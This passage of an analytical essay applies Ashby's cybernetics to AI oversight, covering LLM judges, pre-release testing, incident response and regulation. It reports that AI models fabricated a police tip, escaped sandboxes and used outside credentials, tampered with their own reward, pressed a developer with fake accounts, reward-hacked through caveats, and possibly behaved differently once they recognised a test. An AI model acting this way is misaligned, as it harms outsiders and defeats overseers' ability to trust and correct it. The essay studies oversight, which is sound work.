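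One failed prediction was the ranking of the regulators on IFEval. After seeing the data, Kumar and colleagues noticed that the results followed the precision of the reports, meaning the share of complaints that point to a real fault. They then predicted the same ranking for HaluEval and GSM8K, and it held. But each ranking had only three places, so chance would produce the right order one time in six, and the perfect verdict was almost bound to come first.

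### Access and precision

Precision is likely to matter more when the system already performs well, because a given rate of false alarms can then do more damage. At the start of the IFEval experiment, roughly 1,400 constraints were satisfied and 260 were not. A judge that wrongly flagged a tenth of the satisfied constraints would make about 140 false complaints, more than half the number of real failures.

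The perfect list had almost no false alarms, and it was the best regulator on IFEval even though it contained only information about errors. As in Ashby's water bath, an early error is tolerable, because a mistake in a draft does no harm until somebody uses the draft. Unlike the blind judge, the list was based on a comparison with the right goal.

Giving a judge access to the source achieves little if its comments are imprecise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) asked a model to convert images of tables into web-page code and then revise the result seven times, using comments from a judge that saw the original image each time. On 476 financial tables, the average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Kim then replaced the judge's comments with a general instruction to improve. On the 99 tables that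 completed both versions, the loss was the same size, so the comments made no net difference. On a second dataset, the average hardly changed.

Designers can improve both access and precision with modest trade-offs. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11 per cent of the text, it found 98 per cent as many errors as with the full source but made somewhat more false complaints. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before.

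Even a complete and correct report is useful only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise. After each revision, a program listed every remaining violation. Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for the weakest model to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, the two models that revised the IFEval responses, reached 75.8 and 43.2 per cent in this study, so stronger models might have gained more from the perfect list.

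The quality of the first draft does not fully explain these differences. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen the same drafts, all written by Qwen, and asked for an exact word count, Llama succeeded on 84.6 per cent and Qwen on 15.8 per cent. A larger Qwen model often did not respond to the size of the error. When it was told exactly how many words to add or remove, it typically left the length unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

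## One developer's oversight in 2026: tests before release and responses to incidents

The judges in those experiments checked drafts that nobody had used yet. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, can do harm before anyone checks its work, for instance by submitting a form on a stranger's website. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several such actions in 2026, along with tests it ran before releasing a new model. It did not use Ashby's terms, so applying them below is an interpretation.

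| Ashby's part | Anthropic's oversight |
|---|---|
| Disturbance (D) | Anything that leads a model to exceed its permissions, such as a habit from training or a fault in the set-up of a test |
| Environment (T) | The tools, computers and websites that the model's actions pass through |
| Essential variable (E) | Harm to outside people and systems |
| Goal set (η) | No unauthorised effect on them |
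| Regulator (R) | Staff and automated monitors, with the power to block actions, change the training or hold back a model |

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, sorts oversight by timing. Overseers audit a model before deployment, monitor it during use and investigate incidents afterwards. If E is harm to outsiders, investigating an incident is error control. Monitoring is cause control when the monitor stops an action before it runs, and so before E changes, but error control when the monitor reads the record the next day.

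### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which models exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact.

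Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) details Anthropic's account. An automated test sent the model to randomly chosen web pages to make up tasks and perform them. One page was about a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out forms, so the instructions covered only part of the goal set the company later applied.

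Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. Anthropic had taken 72 days to detect the tip and another 9 to notify the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it among the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The small effect also helps explain the delay. In Ashby's diagram, R receives information about a disturbance through E, but here E had barely changed, so nobody complained to Anthropic, and the company found out only because it searched the logs.

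### What a late discovery costs

Delay made the controller in the heated room overshoot. In Anthropic's case the effect of delay is simpler, because nobody can take back a form once a model has sent it. Suppose a test runs 1,000 times a day and the model sends a false form in one run out of 10,000. On average, the model will have sent 0.1 false forms if the developer finds the fault after one day, and 7.2 if the developer finds it after 72 days. However good the first correction is, the average number of errors before it equals the average number per day multiplied by the days of delay.

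Checking only some of the records lengthens the delay before a fault is caught. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers check a random tenth of the transcripts and recognise every fault they see, the first fault they catch will be, on average, the tenth to occur. If one fault occurs every ten days, they will take an average of 100 days to catch one.

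Anthropic published that account on 31 August, a month after disclosing three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises in another organisation's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic responded with an automated classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. If the error to be prevented is harm to outsiders, the classifier is cause control, though an earlier error prompted Anthropic to build it.

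Anthropic also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for escapes from the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which tests run. The search missed the false police tip, which was already in the logs, because the tip involved no escape and came from Haiku 4.5, which was on sale, while the search covered only unreleased models. Anthropic had improved its defences against the kind of error it knew about, but it did not notice this other kind for another four weeks.

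After finding the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This is buffering, like the walls of the heated room, but it means the evaluations cannot show how models behave on the live web. Anthropic also began to change its training to make such actions less likely, which addresses a cause of the next incident.

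### Rehearsing errors before release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

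Whether such a test is error control or cause control depends on which outcome counts as E. If E is the model's conduct during the test, the test is error control, because the testers learn of a fault only when the model commits it. If E is harm to the public after release, the test is cause control, because the developer learns of the same misconduct before E has changed and can still retrain the model or hold it back.

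In February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. This was a correction after an error in the training run, but it was also prevention for anyone who used the model later.

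A test still differs from the cow's response to cold air because the disturbance is staged. The developer has to use the test to predict what the model will do elsewhere, and any mistake in that prediction directly affects the outcome.

The chance of a violation also grows with the number of runs. If the rate of 3.1 per cent applied to independent runs in ordinary use, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but the test cannot show how much lower.

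UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version often considered that it might be in a test, so its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. A model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when it detects a test will get the same score if the second always detects the test. A developer who sees only the score must make the same decision about both, just as the blind judge had to give the same verdict on a right and a wrong reply.

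It is less clear how a model's awareness of being tested affects real results. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that this awareness influenced what Mythos 5.2 did in 43 per cent of one set of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for another recent model, Opus 5.5. The post's objection is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

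In the incidents disclosed in July, Anthropic had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and it suspects that they explained away evidence that the surroundings were real. Believing they were in a simulation may have made them more reckless. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. During a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Either explanation could also account for the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in the sandbox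 test.

Regulation also requires a defined goal set, η. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but asks what score on the biological tests would have crossed the company's threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that this way of testing will reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. A developer cannot decide when to hold a model back using a threshold that nobody has stated.

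### Rules on reporting and release

Existing and proposed laws divide along similar lines. Incident reporting belongs to error control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the rule does not limit how long detection takes. Government access and approval before release are meant as cause control. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions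 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory, but it had not become law by 4 December (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The division is not exact, because both state laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

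### Do overseers have enough responses?

A common argument is that human reviewers lack the capacity to oversee AI because models act faster and produce more than people can check. Anthropic's review of its training tasks partly supports this argument.

Anthropic trains Claude models on large numbers of tasks with automatic rewards, which it calls environments. A faulty environment may reward a model for cheating. To see what such faults do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not go nearly as far. Removing faulty environments therefore addresses a cause of misconduct before a model learns to misbehave.

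By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that the automated monitors flagged. In April the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairing them.

Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a growing backlog. If monitors raise 120 flags a day and reviewers settle 100, 600 flags are waiting after 30 days, and a new flag waits six days for review. That wait grows by a fifth of a day each day. Once models train on an environment before anyone has looked at its flag, reviewers are correcting errors rather than preventing them. Anthropic's freeze reduced the number of new cases, which helps a regulator as much as adding staff would.

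Ashby's law does not require overseers to have a separate response to every fault. The law assumes that the same response to different faults leads to different outcomes, but stopping a run can make a hundred different faults end harmlessly. If safety were the only goal, that one response might be enough. But developers also want useful work to continue, so overseers have to stop the bad runs and let the good ones go on. This takes only two responses, but overseers also need the information to tell good runs from bad ones.

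Finer responses help when a model is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which Anthropic released its November model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

A response also helps only if the overseer uses it. Chin and colleagues (2026) distinguish the responses a system could make from those it will make. Anthropic's reviewers could keep a faulty environment out of training, but in some cases they dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, and the environment stayed in. More staff would not have prevented these mistakes. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

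Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but reading every transcript cannot make up for worse information. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, UK AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that the information available to monitors is getting worse. Many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

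### Harm that allows no second attempt

Anthropic could learn from the false tip because it did no lasting harm. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. With these, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argued that humanity must therefore foresee them and accept the moral and economic costs of prevention. Ashby's mouse is in the same position, because its first error kills it.

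We also learn little about the risk of catastrophe from a long period without one. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 97 per cent. Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher, even though one is ten times the other.

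But Bostrom's alternative, like any preventive action, depends on a model of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. If the model is wrong, prevention may block the wrong thing or miss the real danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that preventive approaches suit AI badly because its risks are hard to determine before deployment.

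In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. In Ashby's scheme, resilience is partly buffering, which absorbs even disturbances that nobody predicted. Resilience also makes errors survivable, so that feedback has time to correct them.

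This is an adequate reply to Bostrom if the harm from AI builds up gradually, as thirst does in a land animal, or if society can absorb it, but not if the failure is both sudden and total. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI could cause such a failure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon have less reason to think that institutions will set the pace of change.

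Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately assessed reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of models. It concluded that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both, with one type of reversible threat treated on its own. An incident can reveal a mistake about a reversible threat in time to correct it, but the conclusion about irreversible threats has to be right the first time. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
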